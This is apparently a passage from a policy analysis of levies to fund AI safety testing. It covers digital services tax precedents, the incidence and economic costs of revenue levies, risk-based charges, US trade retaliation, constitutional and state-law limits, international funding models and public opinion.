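Digital services taxes are the closest precedent for a levy on AI revenue. Britain has charged 2 per cent of the UK revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces since April 2020. That September, Amazon raised the fees it charges British marketplace sellers by 2 per cent, so a £15 commission on a £100 sale became £15.30. The tax doesn't cover goods that Amazon sells itself, so the increase fell on sellers that compete with Amazon on its own site. Apple passed the cost of digital services taxes to app developers in Britain, France and Italy by reducing their share of sales.

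Google added a surcharge to advertisers' bills. The table compares the tax rate in six countries with the surcharge Google announced in each between 2020 and 2024. Canada has since abandoned its tax.

| Country | Digital services tax | Google's surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 5% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2% | 2% |
| Canada | 3% | 2.5% |
| France | 3% | 2% |
| Spain | 3% | 2% |
| Turkey | 7.5% | 5% |

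Google adds a 2% surcharge to advertising bills in Britain and Spain. For £100 of British advertising, it bills £102, pays £2.04 in tax and keeps £99.96. For €100 of Spanish advertising, it bills €102, pays €3.06 in tax and keeps €98.94, so the surcharge recovers about two-thirds of the Spanish tax.

The surcharges show whom Google billed, but they are weaker evidence of who lost money. Google sells most of its advertising by auction. An advertiser willing to pay £1 for a click can bid 98p, and the 2 per cent surcharge brings the total to almost £1. If every advertiser did this, Google would bear the whole tax despite adding a surcharge to each bill. The number of advertising slots changes little with their price, so the supply elasticity is low and, by the formula, buyers bear a small share of the tax. In practice, advertisers may be slow to adjust their bids, or may not adjust them at all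 for such a small surcharge.

A 2019 study by Deloitte's French tax firm, Taj, predicted that consumers would bear 55 per cent of France's tax, businesses that use the platforms 40 per cent, and the large technology companies only 5 per cent. A trade association for technology companies commissioned the study, which was completed before the tax took effect. The later surcharges make it plausible that the companies passed on much of the tax, but they don't confirm that the companies bore as little as 5 per cent.

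An AI developer might find it easier than Google does to pass on a levy, because the developer sells subscriptions and tokens at listed prices. If all developers pay the same 3 per cent, they can raise their prices without losing customers to one another. But if New York divided its costs among companies according to their group revenue and one conglomerate owed most of the bill, that conglomerate would struggle to recover the money from AI customers, because its rivals could undercut it.

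### Why 3 per cent of revenue can be a heavy charge

A levy on revenue looks small next to a tax on profits, but a company pays it out of whatever remains after its other costs. If a company has $1 billion of revenue and a 10 per cent profit margin, it makes $100 million. A 3 per cent levy costs $30 million, or 30 per cent of its profit, if prices and sales don't change. The share taken is the levy rate divided by the margin:

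| Profit margin | Profit on $1 billion of revenue | Share taken by a 3% levy | Share taken by a 0.02% levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $400 million | 7.5% | 0.05% |
| 25% | $250 million | 12% | 0.08% |
| 10% | $100 million | 30% | 0.2% |
| 3% | $30 million | 100% | 0.67% |

A company that breaks even would lose $30 million under the larger levy. It could avoid the loss by raising prices by 3.1 per cent, provided no customers left.

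Companies could normally deduct the levy from their taxable profit, but it would still reduce their profit by the same percentage after tax as before tax. At a corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, the company with a 10 per cent margin would keep $79 million without the levy and $55.3 million with it, which is 30 per cent less.

The levy also takes a larger share of profit in bad years. If that company's margin fell to 5 per cent while its revenue stayed the same, the 3 per cent levy would take 60 per cent of its profit. Representative Casar's bill uses the 3 per cent rate, whereas Ofcom expected to charge online platforms about 0.02 per cent.

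### Investment and useful innovation

A levy that lowers the return on data centres will stop companies from building some of them. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Brian Albrecht argues that a tax on computing would discourage the investment that makes AI cheaper and more widely available. He compares it to taxing ladders to help people who climb trees with their bare hands. *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*, from the Reason Foundation, an American free-market group, predicts harm to productivity and innovation.

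*Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) explains which taxes discourage investment. It separates the normal return, the minimum investors need to go ahead, from *rent*, which is anything above that. If investors need 10 per cent and a data centre earns 30, they will still build it after a tax takes part of the extra 20. If it earns only 10.2 per cent, a tax that costs them half a percentage point stops it. A tax on computing falls on both the normal return and rent, so Korinek and Lockwood consider it a poor way to raise money while people still consume most of what the economy produces. They argue it would become more useful if autonomous AI systems someday absorbed much of that output.

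In theory, a government can tax only rent by letting companies deduct investment immediately but not letting them deduct interest. Suppose a company invests $100 and earns $110 a year later. At a 20 per cent rate, the deduction saves it $20 on its other taxes, so the investment costs it $80. It then pays $22 in tax on the $110 and keeps $88, which is still a 10 per cent return on its $80.

This works only if the company has other profits to deduct the investment from, and many AI developers have none. Suppose investors put $100 into each of ten new developers. Nine fail, and the tenth returns $1,100, for an overall gain of 10 per cent. If the winner can deduct only its own $100, it owes $200 at a 20 per cent rate and the investors keep $900, so they lose 10 per cent overall. The government could prevent this by covering a share of the failed developers' losses, but few governments would want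 to pay bankrupt AI companies.

A related difficulty, according to Korinek and Lockwood, is that a high profit may only compensate investors for the risk they took. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, agree that a tax on a true windfall does not reduce investment, but warn that such windfalls are hard to capture and that real revenue may be years away.

These findings concern taxes that would fund much of a government. Korinek and Lockwood leave out of their analysis taxes meant to correct the harm that AI causes, including existential risk, though they list taxing such harms among the accepted principles of tax policy. Korinek has an unpaid advisory role at Anthropic, according to Brookings, which published a summary of the research. Gordon and Patel mainly object that a tax on AI would do little about the federal debt, which the Congressional Budget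 Office expects to reach 175 per cent of GDP by 2056. Their objection has little relevance to a levy meant to pay testers, though it is fair against a tax meant to balance the budget.

A small safety levy would barely affect investment. Even if a 1 per cent rise in costs reduced the four largest technology companies' capital spending by 2 per cent, a levy of $90 million would reduce that spending by about $180 million, the amount they spend in a little over two hours. The tax system also already favours large technology companies. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, more than 800 times the levy.

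The objection applies much more strongly to a 20 per cent levy on profits. It also applies, in a different way, to the work that a levy pays for. If a developer expected a new model to earn $12 billion a year and a test delayed its release by an extra month, the developer would collect about $1 billion later than planned and might lose some of it to a rival. Its share of the testers' budget might be a few million dollars. Developers therefore have far more reason to care about how quickly and how well the institution works than about what it costs.

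### An advantage for foreign rivals

The AI Daily Brief warns that a levy on American developers alone would drive customers to foreign ones, but this depends heavily on the rate. If a business spends $1 million a year on tokens and its supplier passes on the whole levy, switching to an untaxed foreign supplier would save it $30,000 a year at a rate of 3 per cent, which might justify a few weeks of an engineer's time. At 0.02 per cent, it would save $200 a year, too little to justify rewriting its software.

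Under a levy on domestic training alone, a British developer could owe $100 million for a model while a foreign competitor selling to the same customers owed nothing. Basing the levy on where the customer is removes most of the foreign competitor's advantage, though it can provoke foreign governments. It also lets American developers compete abroad without the extra cost, as exporters do under value added tax.

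Neither design covers free foreign models that businesses run on their own machines, so even a levy that treats all sellers alike gives these models a slight advantage. The advantage would be trivial at the rates needed for cost recovery, but a levy of several per cent could encourage businesses to use models that safety institutions have less chance to monitor or withdraw.

### New companies and the cliff at the threshold

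Large companies can spread the fixed costs of a levy over more sales. A developer that owes $40,000 may pay its accountants more than that to calculate it. A charge on new training runs also disadvantages latecomers, because companies don't owe it on models they trained before the law took effect.

Exempting smaller companies solves much of this but can create a cliff, like the $4 million jump under equal shares. Suppose developers have 10 per cent profit margins, and those with more than $500 million in revenue owe a 3 per cent levy on all of it. A developer with $499 million in revenue owes nothing and keeps a profit of $49.9 million. With $501 million, it owes $15.03 million and keeps $35.07 million. Its profit would not return to $49.9 million until its revenue reached about $713 million.

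Companies respond to thresholds like this, where crossing a line suddenly raises what they owe. Researchers have found an unusual number of British firms with turnover just below the level at which they must register for value added tax. An AI developer could stay below the threshold by delaying a contract until January or turning away customers, neither of which would improve safety.

A better rule would charge only revenue above the threshold. The developer with $501 million would then owe $30,000. A company with $50 billion would owe $1.485 billion instead of $1.5 billion, so the government would lose 1 per cent of what the largest payers owe. The threshold should still apply to affiliates' combined revenue, as New York's does, or a large group could split itself into several exempt companies.

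### A tax on other businesses' tools

Businesses use AI to produce other goods and services. Korinek and Lockwood cite the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who showed in 1971 that a government raising revenue should generally avoid distorting how businesses produce. Suppose a bank can process a batch of documents for $100 with AI or $102 with clerks. A 3 per cent levy raises the cost of AI to $103, so the bank uses the clerks. The work then takes $2 more of society's resources, and the levy raises no revenue from it.

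This is why Korinek and Lockwood favour the exemption for business users described earlier. In an example TaxProf Blog takes from a New York Times article, the government would tax a person using ChatGPT to write a love letter but not one using it to build an advertising campaign. The Diamond and Mirrlees result doesn't rule out a charge for harm that a business imposes on others, so a safety levy could cover both personal and business use.

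The waste from a tax also rises much faster than its rate. In a competitive market with constant costs, the usual approximation is:

Waste = ½ × demand elasticity × rate² × revenue

With an elasticity of 1 and $100 billion of AI sales, a 3 per cent levy raises about $3 billion a year and wastes about $45 million, while a 0.02 per cent levy raises $20 million and wastes about $2,000. Only a bank whose clerks and AI cost almost the same would switch to clerks because of the smaller levy. If developers have market power, the waste is larger, because they already sell less than a competitive market would and each lost sale does more damage. The credits described earlier would keep the levy from building up each time a model is resold.

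### The same rate for careful and careless companies

Suppose two developers each have $10 billion of AI revenue, and only one spends $200 million a year on safeguards. Under a 3 per cent levy, each owes $300 million. The other developer's costs are still $200 million lower, and it can use the difference to cut prices. Because the levy charges both the same, any reward for taking care has to come from customers, the courts or regulation.

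Legal economists distinguish between how safely a company does something (care) and how much of it the company does (activity). A flat levy affects only activity. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly concludes that premiums for frontier AI insurance may do little to make companies more careful, because insurers will struggle to price the risk of a particular company. But even crude premiums could discourage companies from deploying too much too quickly. Insurers can also refuse to cover a company until it adopts better practices.

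#### Charging more for higher risk

The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures customers' deposits, has charged riskier banks more since 1993. A large bank's basic rate is now 5 to 32 cents a year for every $100 of its assessment base, which is roughly its liabilities. The FDIC sets the rate using examiners' ratings and financial data, and it can check its methods against thousands of bank failures since the 1930s.

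From 1996 to 2006, more than 90 per cent of banks paid nothing for deposit insurance, because the law barred the FDIC from charging highly rated banks while its fund was above a target. The financial crisis then left the fund with a deficit of about $21 billion by the end of 2009. A safety institution that relied on charges to poorly rated AI developers could run short of money in the same way, after years when every developer looked safe.

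Cost recovery avoids this problem because the total is fixed and the ratings only change how companies divide it. But the amounts may be too small to change how companies train models. In the earlier example, Company A owes $6.71 million of New York's $20 million budget when AI revenue determines the shares. If A failed an audit and its revenue counted double, it would owe $10.05 million. The extra $3.34 million is about 0.007 per cent of A's revenue.

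A discount on a larger levy would be enough to influence A. Cutting its rate from 3 to 2 per cent would save it $470 million a year. A saving that large would also give A good reason to hire lawyers to challenge the audit, and to train its models to do well on the tests whether or not they became safer.

#### How anyone would measure the risk

The biggest difficulty is that nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. If one developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance, their chances of going ten years without one are 99.0 per cent and 99.9 per cent. A decade without disasters would therefore provide almost no evidence about which company should pay ten times as much.

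Smaller incidents are more common, but charging for them would give companies a reason to hide them. Basing charges on audits has a similar weakness, because a developer that looks harder for dangerous behaviour in its models will probably find more of it and could pay more than one that hardly looked. Tests can show that a model can help with an attack, but the risk also depends on who can use the model, how well its safeguards work and whether someone can steal it.

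*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government promise to cover developers' liability for disasters too large for private insurers, and charge each developer a compulsory fee based on experts' estimates of its risk. The plan addresses a gap in liability law. If a company worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of damage, its victims can recover at most a tenth of their losses, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't make the company take the other $900 billion into account.

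The experts would include developers' own employees, who know the most and have the strongest reason to understate the danger. Trout would encourage honest answers with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an opinion and predicts what the others will say, and opinions that turn out to be more common than predicted are rewarded. If 40 per cent call a developer high-risk when the experts had predicted 25 per cent, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. In theory, when there are many experts and the others answer honestly, each one does best by answering honestly too. But if a developer could save $100 million by having its experts call it safe, no realistic bonus would keep them honest, so the survey would probably have to exclude them from rating their own employer.

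Trout also recommends spending the fees on safety research through quadratic financing, which favours projects that several contributors support. To find a project's total funding, the government adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the result. If four developers each give $1 million, the project receives $16 million, of which the fees supply $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the project receives only that $4 million. This directs money to research that is useful across the industry, but it also gives the companies a large say in what researchers study, and work that would embarrass all of them might attract no contributions.

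A more modest approach is to charge for things officials can check. For example, a developer whose model fails a test could pay for the retest. If each retest cost about $4 million, the earlier figure for each of NIST's reports, a developer whose models repeatedly failed would pay noticeably more than one whose models passed. The institution would not have to estimate the probability of a disaster, and the charge would still count as cost recovery. The institution should not keep more than the retest costs, or it would gain by failing models. Safety rules, penalties and liability would still have to provide the main pressure to be careful.

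### Slowing AI down, as a cost or an aim

Some people want slower AI development, which this section has so far counted as a cost. The Cato Institute (2026), which opposes taxes on AI, quotes the Nobel-winning economist Simon Johnson as calling a tax on computing "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation". Business Report, summarising a Wall Street Journal article, lists slowing "runaway automation" among supporters' reasons, along with helping displaced workers. Ramzanali says taxes could discourage speculative investment. The designers of the data tax described earlier wanted to make training the largest general models unaffordable.

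The safety argument for slowing down is that testers and researchers need time to catch up. A developer that releases its next model six months later gives outsiders six more months to learn how to test it. The delay also postpones any good the model would have done, such as finding a medicine. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mostly on how likely a disaster is and whether anyone would use the extra time to prevent it.

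Gordon and Patel point out that the data tax's conflict between slowing AI and raising money applies to AI taxes generally. Suppose AI sales are $100 billion without a levy and fall by 1 per cent for each percentage point of the rate. A levy of 0.09 per cent raises about $90 million and reduces sales by less than a tenth of a per cent. A levy of 50 per cent halves sales and raises $25 billion, while a levy of 100 per cent ends sales and raises nothing.

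Nobody could predict with much confidence how much a given levy rate would slow AI development. Investors who expect a developer to dominate the market may keep funding it through years of losses, with or without a levy. A company short of money might cut its safety team before the engineers who build its next product. If a government wants to delay particular models, permits like those suggested in reply to the data tax would work better than a levy, and it could then set the levy to raise what the safety institution needs.

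## Legal limits, trade retaliation and political support

Most developers of frontier models are American, so a safety levy in Britain, Canada or the EU would fall mainly on American companies. Digital services taxes already fall mainly on American search engines, social networks and marketplaces, and the United States has repeatedly threatened tariffs in response.

### The British and French taxes

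Britain's digital services tax applies to groups that earn more than £500 million worldwide from the taxed services, including more than £25 million from British users. The tax raised £380 million in 2021/22, almost 40 per cent above the original forecast, and £808 million in 2024/25, according to the UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes* (2026) reports receipts of £944 million in 2025/26. Only 32 companies paid, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Share of Non-US Companies Paying UK Digital Services Tax Rises* (2026), so the average bill was nearly £30 million.

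The tax cost £6.3 million to set up, and the revenue service has found no avoidance. The government was reviewing its own tax, but the receipts support that finding, because the original forecast had allowed for some avoidance.

France charges a 3 per cent tax on targeted advertising and on platforms that connect users. The tax applies to groups with more than €750 million of worldwide revenue and €25 million of French revenue. Castellani and Bataille, in *Amendement N° CF411*, put the yield at about €750 million a year, and another amendment published by the Assemblée nationale cites a forecast of €881 million for 2026. Castellani and Bataille proposed doubling the rate to 6 per cent but withdrew their amendment before any debate. Mercier, Brun and colleagues (2026) proposed the same increase in *Amendement N° CF123* in January 2026, but it was defeated.

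Ministers could cover the AI Security Institute's annual budget with about 6 per cent of the revenue from Britain's tax, without charging anyone more. But the government has promised to abolish the tax once countries agree on a global replacement, and the institute would then need another source of income.

Tax Justice UK's open letter *Don't cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026) asks the prime minister and chancellor to keep the digital services tax and extend it to AI companies. A 2 per cent tax on £3 billion of British AI revenue would raise £60 million, enough to fund the institute if ministers reserved the money for it.

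Such an extension would need to drop the present tax's relief for low-margin services. A service with an operating margin below 2.5 per cent can choose a lower charge, equal to 0.8 times its margin multiplied by its taxable revenue. On £1 billion of revenue and a 1 per cent margin, it pays £8 million instead of £20 million. A service that makes a loss pays nothing, so the relief would exempt the same developers that a profits levy misses.

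### The threat of tariffs

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative impose tariffs on a country whose practices are unreasonable or discriminatory and burden American commerce. The office must first investigate, take public comments and hold a hearing. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, notes that the office ruled against the British tax in January 2021.

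That June, the office announced tariffs of 25 per cent on goods from Austria, Britain, India, Italy, Spain and Turkey, and immediately postponed them for 180 days, according to One News Page's *U.S. Imposes Tariffs on Six Countries Over Digital Taxes*. The United States dropped the tariffs before they took effect, after the countries promised to withdraw their taxes once a global agreement on taxing large multinationals came into force. The agreement has still not come into force.

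Canada gave way under more direct pressure. It had adopted a 3 per cent tax retroactive to 2022, and companies expected to owe roughly $2 billion when the first payments fell due on 30 June 2025. President Trump broke off trade talks three days before the deadline, and Canada announced on 29 June that it would withdraw the tax. Talks resumed, but Trump broke them off again in October over a television advertisement paid for by the province of Ontario.

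In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on any country that taxes American technology companies in this way (Ingham, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants*). The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the threat to Britain was serious but had no deadline, and that the United States would not let other governments treat its companies as an easy source of money (El Balad, *الممثل التجاري الأمريكي : ترامب لا يمزح بشأن فرض رسوم 100% على بريطانيا*). Washington had also suspended a separate technology agreement with Britain to gain concessions.

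British ministers had called the digital services tax a red line, but by 19 August they had signalled that they might reconsider it, according to Ventura's *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (2026). In December, LBC's *White House 'concerned' by proposal to extend BBC licence fee* (2026) still described the tax as raising money.

Trump has less legal power to carry out the threat than he did. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under an emergency law. On 25 November the administration proposed replacing many of them through Section 301. Hunton's *USTR’s New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) explains that Section 301's slower procedure makes the new tariffs harder to overturn. The proposals cover 14 economies, including the EU but not Britain or Canada, and concern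 excess industrial capacity rather than digital taxes. But they show that the administration will use Section 301 very broadly, and the 2021 findings could help it act sooner against Britain.

Britain sells the United States about £60 billion of goods a year. If a 100 per cent tariff halved those sales, British exporters would lose £30 billion a year over a tax that raises less than £1 billion. Even a small chance of that outcome would be a strong argument against a £60 million safety levy. In 2021, by contrast, American officials aimed to collect no more in tariffs than the taxes cost American companies. Under that approach, they could respond to a £60 million levy with a 25 per cent tariff on £240 million of British goods, which the British economy could easily absorb.

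### Whether a fee provokes the same response

A charge can draw objections from the United States even if it is called a fee. Britain has considered requiring households that watch Netflix and similar services to pay the television licence fee of £180 a year. According to The Straits Times' *US warns Britain not to extend BBC TV licence to streaming users*, the State Department objected that the change would discriminate against American companies and hurt consumers. It objected even though British households would have paid the fee and the government had not yet decided to extend it.

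Canada's charge on streaming services is closer to a safety levy because companies pay it and the money is earmarked. In 2024 the broadcasting regulator ordered large streaming services to give 5 per cent of their Canadian revenue to funds that mostly support Canadian programmes and local news. The US Trade Representative has listed the charge as a trade barrier. The US government also obtained a promise from the EU in 2025 not to adopt network usage fees, which large platforms would pay for the traffic they send over telecommunications networks.

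Charges that recover a regulator's costs seem to have fared better so far. American officials have attacked the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act mainly over their fines and their effect on speech, and have said much less about the supervisory fees. This may be because the fees are small, or because officials who want to weaken the laws as a whole see little point in disputing how regulators fund their work. This is encouraging for a safety levy, but the evidence covers only two fees, and companies did not have to start paying Ofcom's until 2026.

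A British, European or Canadian levy would be easiest to defend if it charged domestic and foreign developers by the same rule. If its revenue threshold exempted France's Mistral or Canada's Cohere and the levy applied only to American companies, US officials would say this was deliberate. The government could also defend the levy by publishing accounts to show that it raised no more than the cost of supervision. It could also point out that New York charges developers for the same purpose, although the Trump administration dislikes New York's law too.

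In the EU, the choice between a tax and a fee also determines how many governments have to agree. An EU tax needs the consent of all 27, and a proposed digital services tax failed in 2019 after several refused to support it. The Digital Services Act, including its supervisory fee, needed only a qualified majority, normally 15 countries with 65 per cent of the population. The AI Act has no such fee. The Commission could propose one to fund the AI Office, but any government that saw it as a disguised tax could challenge it in court.

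### What Congress can charge

The US Constitution gives Congress broad power to tax. A federal tax on AI revenue or computing would probably count as an excise, which only has to apply uniformly across the country. The Sixteenth Amendment also permits taxes on income, including company profits.

A tax on shares, like the one Senator Sanders proposes, is more vulnerable to legal challenge. A *direct tax* that is not an income tax must raise money from each state in proportion to its population. If the courts classed a tax on shares as a direct tax, a state with 2 per cent of Americans would have to supply 2 per cent of the revenue even if it had no AI companies, which would make the tax unworkable. Defenders could argue that it is an excise on running an AI business, and the Supreme Court has left open how far Congress can tax what people own rather than what they earn. Shareholders could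 also argue that the government was taking their property without compensation.

The Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows fees that match the service provided. Congress once charged 0.125 per cent of the value of cargo to maintain harbours. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that this charge was a tax and struck it down for exports, because the value of a cargo does not reflect how much its owner uses a harbour. The charge on a $10 million shipment of microchips would have been a hundred times the charge on a $100,000 shipment of gravel, although the gravel needs far more room.

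Lawyers also asked whether Nvidia and AMD's August 2025 agreement to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China was a forbidden export tax. It is less clear whether the ban covers tokens sold to customers abroad, since the clause protects "articles" and courts have mostly applied it to goods.

A federal agency also can't create a fee on its own to cover its whole budget. A 1952 law lets agencies charge for services, but in *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974) the Supreme Court limited those charges to the value the payer receives. Under that law, the American testing centre might be able to bill a developer for a test the developer requested, but it probably could not charge for research that benefits everyone.

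Congress can solve this by writing a specific charge into law, as it did for pipelines. Since 1986, pipeline operators have paid fees to fund the federal programme that inspects pipelines for safety. The law lets the Department of Transportation divide the cost among operators by length of pipeline, volume carried, revenue or a combination of these, and caps the total at 105 per cent of what Congress appropriates for the programme. The Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989). That decision and the 2025 ruling on the telephone subsidy fund give a federal safety levy a strong legal model. If Congress appropriated $27 million for testing frontier models, a similar law would cap the total collected from developers at $28.35 million.

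Whether a charge is legally a tax or a fee also affects how a bill moves through Congress. Bills that raise general revenue must start in the House. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that this rule does not cover charges that fund a particular programme, so a senator could introduce a cost-recovery fee. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes to end debate. Budget bills need only a simple majority, but their provisions must be mainly about money. A tax on AI revenue would qualify more easily than a new regulator with the power to inspect models.

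### What the states can charge

States can tax companies based elsewhere, but the Supreme Court has long read the Constitution's commerce clause as limiting how they do so. Under *Complete Auto Transit v. Brady* (1977), the company must have a real connection to the state, and the tax must not discriminate against interstate business. The tax must also cover only a fair share of the company's interstate business and be fairly related to what the state provides.

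Suppose a developer has revenue of $10 billion, of which $400 million comes from New York. If New York taxed all of that revenue at 3 per cent, the developer would owe $300 million. If all 50 states did the same, it would owe $15 billion, one and a half times its revenue. If each state instead taxed only the revenue from within its borders, New York would collect $12 million, and all the states together would collect at most 3 per cent of the developer's revenue.

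New York's assessment cannot multiply in quite this way because it covers only a regulator's costs. But charging every developer the same amount carries a legal risk. In 1987 the Supreme Court struck down Pennsylvania's flat annual charges on lorries because lorries that only passed through the state paid far more per mile than local ones. A developer with few New York customers could object to a $4 million bill on the same grounds. Dividing the cost in proportion to each developer's New York revenue would be safest, although the charges would then match less closely the work each developer caused.

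The federal Internet Tax Freedom Act, which Congress passed in 1998 and made permanent in 2016, also limits states by banning discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. A state cannot tax an online sale if it leaves a similar sale by other means untaxed. However, the Act does not treat a fee for "a specific privilege, service, or benefit" as a tax. New York can argue that its assessment pays for the privilege of operating a frontier model under supervision. A state that collected 3 per cent of AI revenue for its general budget could not use that defence.

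#### Maryland's tax on digital advertising

Maryland tested these limits in 2021 with the first state tax on digital advertising. The tax applies to revenue from advertisements shown in the state, but the rate depends on the company's revenue worldwide:

| Annual worldwide revenue | Rate on Maryland digital advertising |
|---|---|
| $100 million to $1 billion | 2.5% |
| Over $1 billion to $5 billion | 5% |
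| Over $5 billion to $15 billion | 7.5% |
| Over $15 billion | 10% |

A company that earns $10 million from digital advertising in Maryland owes $250,000 in tax if its worldwide revenue is $500 million, and $1 million if its worldwide revenue is $20 billion. Newspapers owe nothing on printed advertisements.

In 2022 a Maryland judge ruled in a case brought by Comcast that the tax violated the Internet Tax Freedom Act, the commerce clause and the First Amendment. The state's highest court set that ruling aside in 2023 because Comcast should have gone through the state's tax appeals process first, and it did not decide whether the tax was lawful. Apple, Google and others have sought refunds in the Maryland Tax Court. In a separate 2025 case, a federal appeals court held that Maryland could not stop companies from telling customers about the tax in a separate line on their bills.

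A state tax on AI revenue would face a similar legal fight, though a chatbot's offline equivalent is harder to name than that of a digital advertisement, which has an obvious counterpart in print. A challenger might point to a consultant who answers the same questions by telephone and pays no such tax, and the state could reply that the two services are not alike. Maryland kept collecting while companies sued, so a legal challenge doesn't automatically stop the income. But if the state lost, a safety institution that had hired staff with the money could have to fund years of refunds.

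#### The federal campaign against state AI laws

Congress could also remove the regulation that an assessment pays for. A 2025 budget bill included a ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban. In December, Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. Under the order, states with AI laws the administration considered onerous could also lose some broadband grants, and officials had to draft federal legislation to override such laws.

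An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To override one, the administration needs a new federal statute or a court ruling that an existing federal statute conflicts with it. If Congress barred states from regulating how companies develop frontier models, DIGIT would have little to administer and almost nothing to charge for. A general state tax on AI revenue might survive if the federal law overrode only regulation. An assessment tied to a regulator is therefore more exposed to such a law than a general tax is, although the same tie helps protect it from the ban on internet taxes.

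Republicans who want an override have little time. Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections and will lead both the House and the Senate from January, according to News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026).

### An international fund

An international fund could pay for tests that every country uses. It would also prevent 50 governments from each charging the same developer for much the same work. No international body can tax companies on its own authority, so states would have to grant that power by treaty or collect the money themselves.

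International agencies usually leave it to national governments to collect the money. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, bills its member states, and each decides how to raise its share. An AI safety institution could be funded the same way, with governments recovering their shares from developers, but it would still depend on those governments to pay. If the largest contributor had been paying a quarter of a $100 million budget and stopped, the institution would lose $25 million.

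The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds bill companies directly. Anyone who receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea in a member country must contribute in proportion to the amount. Governments only report how much each recipient received. The money compensates victims of tanker spills in member countries, whatever flag the ship flew. An AI fund could work similarly if each member reported how much developers earned from its residents. If those earnings totalled $20 billion a year, a 0.5 per cent charge would fund a $100 million institute.

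Charging by the customer's location also reduces the benefit of staying out, because a developer based in a non-member country would still pay on its sales in member countries. But the non-member's residents would pay nothing and still get much of the protection. The oil funds compensate only for damage in member countries, but an AI institute could hardly limit the benefits of a safer model to its members. It could give members earlier access to its findings, but that would leave everyone else somewhat less safe.

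The global minimum tax has a stronger way to deal with countries that stay out. It taxes the profits of large multinationals at a minimum of 15 per cent. If a company pays 5 per cent at home on €1 billion of profit, other countries can in principle collect the missing €100 million. The UK government reports that Britain, the EU's members and many other countries have adopted the tax. But the United States refused to accept the rule for its own companies, and in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies.

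The United States has also used threats to oppose an international charge. In October 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization were due to adopt a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions that would have paid into a common fund. The United States threatened countries that supported the charge with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions. Members then voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

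Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to agree on common AI standards at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays Politico's reporting, says he would need approval from both the United States and China, and that few people know what form the pact would take. A fund would be harder to agree on than standards. The most feasible version is probably a small group of willing countries that pool money for testing, recover it from their domestic developers, and allow the United States to join later. American and Chinese laboratories could still refuse to give the group early access to their models.

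### Public opinion

Polls find support for taxing AI, but campaign groups sponsored those that ask about it most directly. Ramzanali cites two from 2026:

| Sponsor and pollster | People surveyed | What they supported | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project 270; Impact Research and others | Registered voters in presidential battleground states | New taxes on AI and big technology companies | 64% |
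| Working Families Power; Justice Research Group | Working-class voters | Taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to fund support for workers | 69% |

Neither result describes the whole country. Working Families Power campaigns for workers, and its question mentions both an unpopular act by the companies and a sympathetic use for the money. The same people might answer differently if asked about a tax that added 60 cents to a $20 subscription. Both polls are also about large taxes rather than a small charge for testing. They suggest that voters wouldn't punish a politician for charging AI companies, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone would vote for a safety levy in particular.

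In 2025, Gallup surveyed about 3,000 American adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. About 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant AI developed more slowly. The sample was national and the sponsor does not campaign for AI taxes, but the question did not mention who should pay. El Balad describes Britain's digital services tax as popular, which helps to explain why ministers resisted giving it up.

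### Where the politicians, companies and critics stand

The Trump administration opposes foreign charges on American technology companies and state regulation of AI because it thinks both weaken the country's lead. But it does not generally object to taking money or shares from companies. The government acquired about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and Reason reports that Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have called for the AI industry to fund direct payments to the public. He has not proposed that developers pay for the testing centre, although his 2027 budget would more than double its funding.

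Leading Democrats and Sanders mostly want to help workers and protect the tax system. The federal government expects to collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes and $404 billion in corporate taxes in 2026, according to Congressional Budget Office figures cited by Bloomberg Tax. A shift of income from workers to companies would therefore leave a large gap in revenue. Senator Kelly told Bloomberg Tax that a tax was one possible way to pay for his fund and that he had discussed the options with AI companies.

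From January, Democrats can hold hearings and pass bills in the House, and they may be able to pass a tax in the Senate with a simple majority. Trump can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A small fee has a better chance than a large tax, because Congress could attach it to a spending bill that he wanted to sign. But most Democratic proposals are about jobs, so somebody would first have to make testing a priority.

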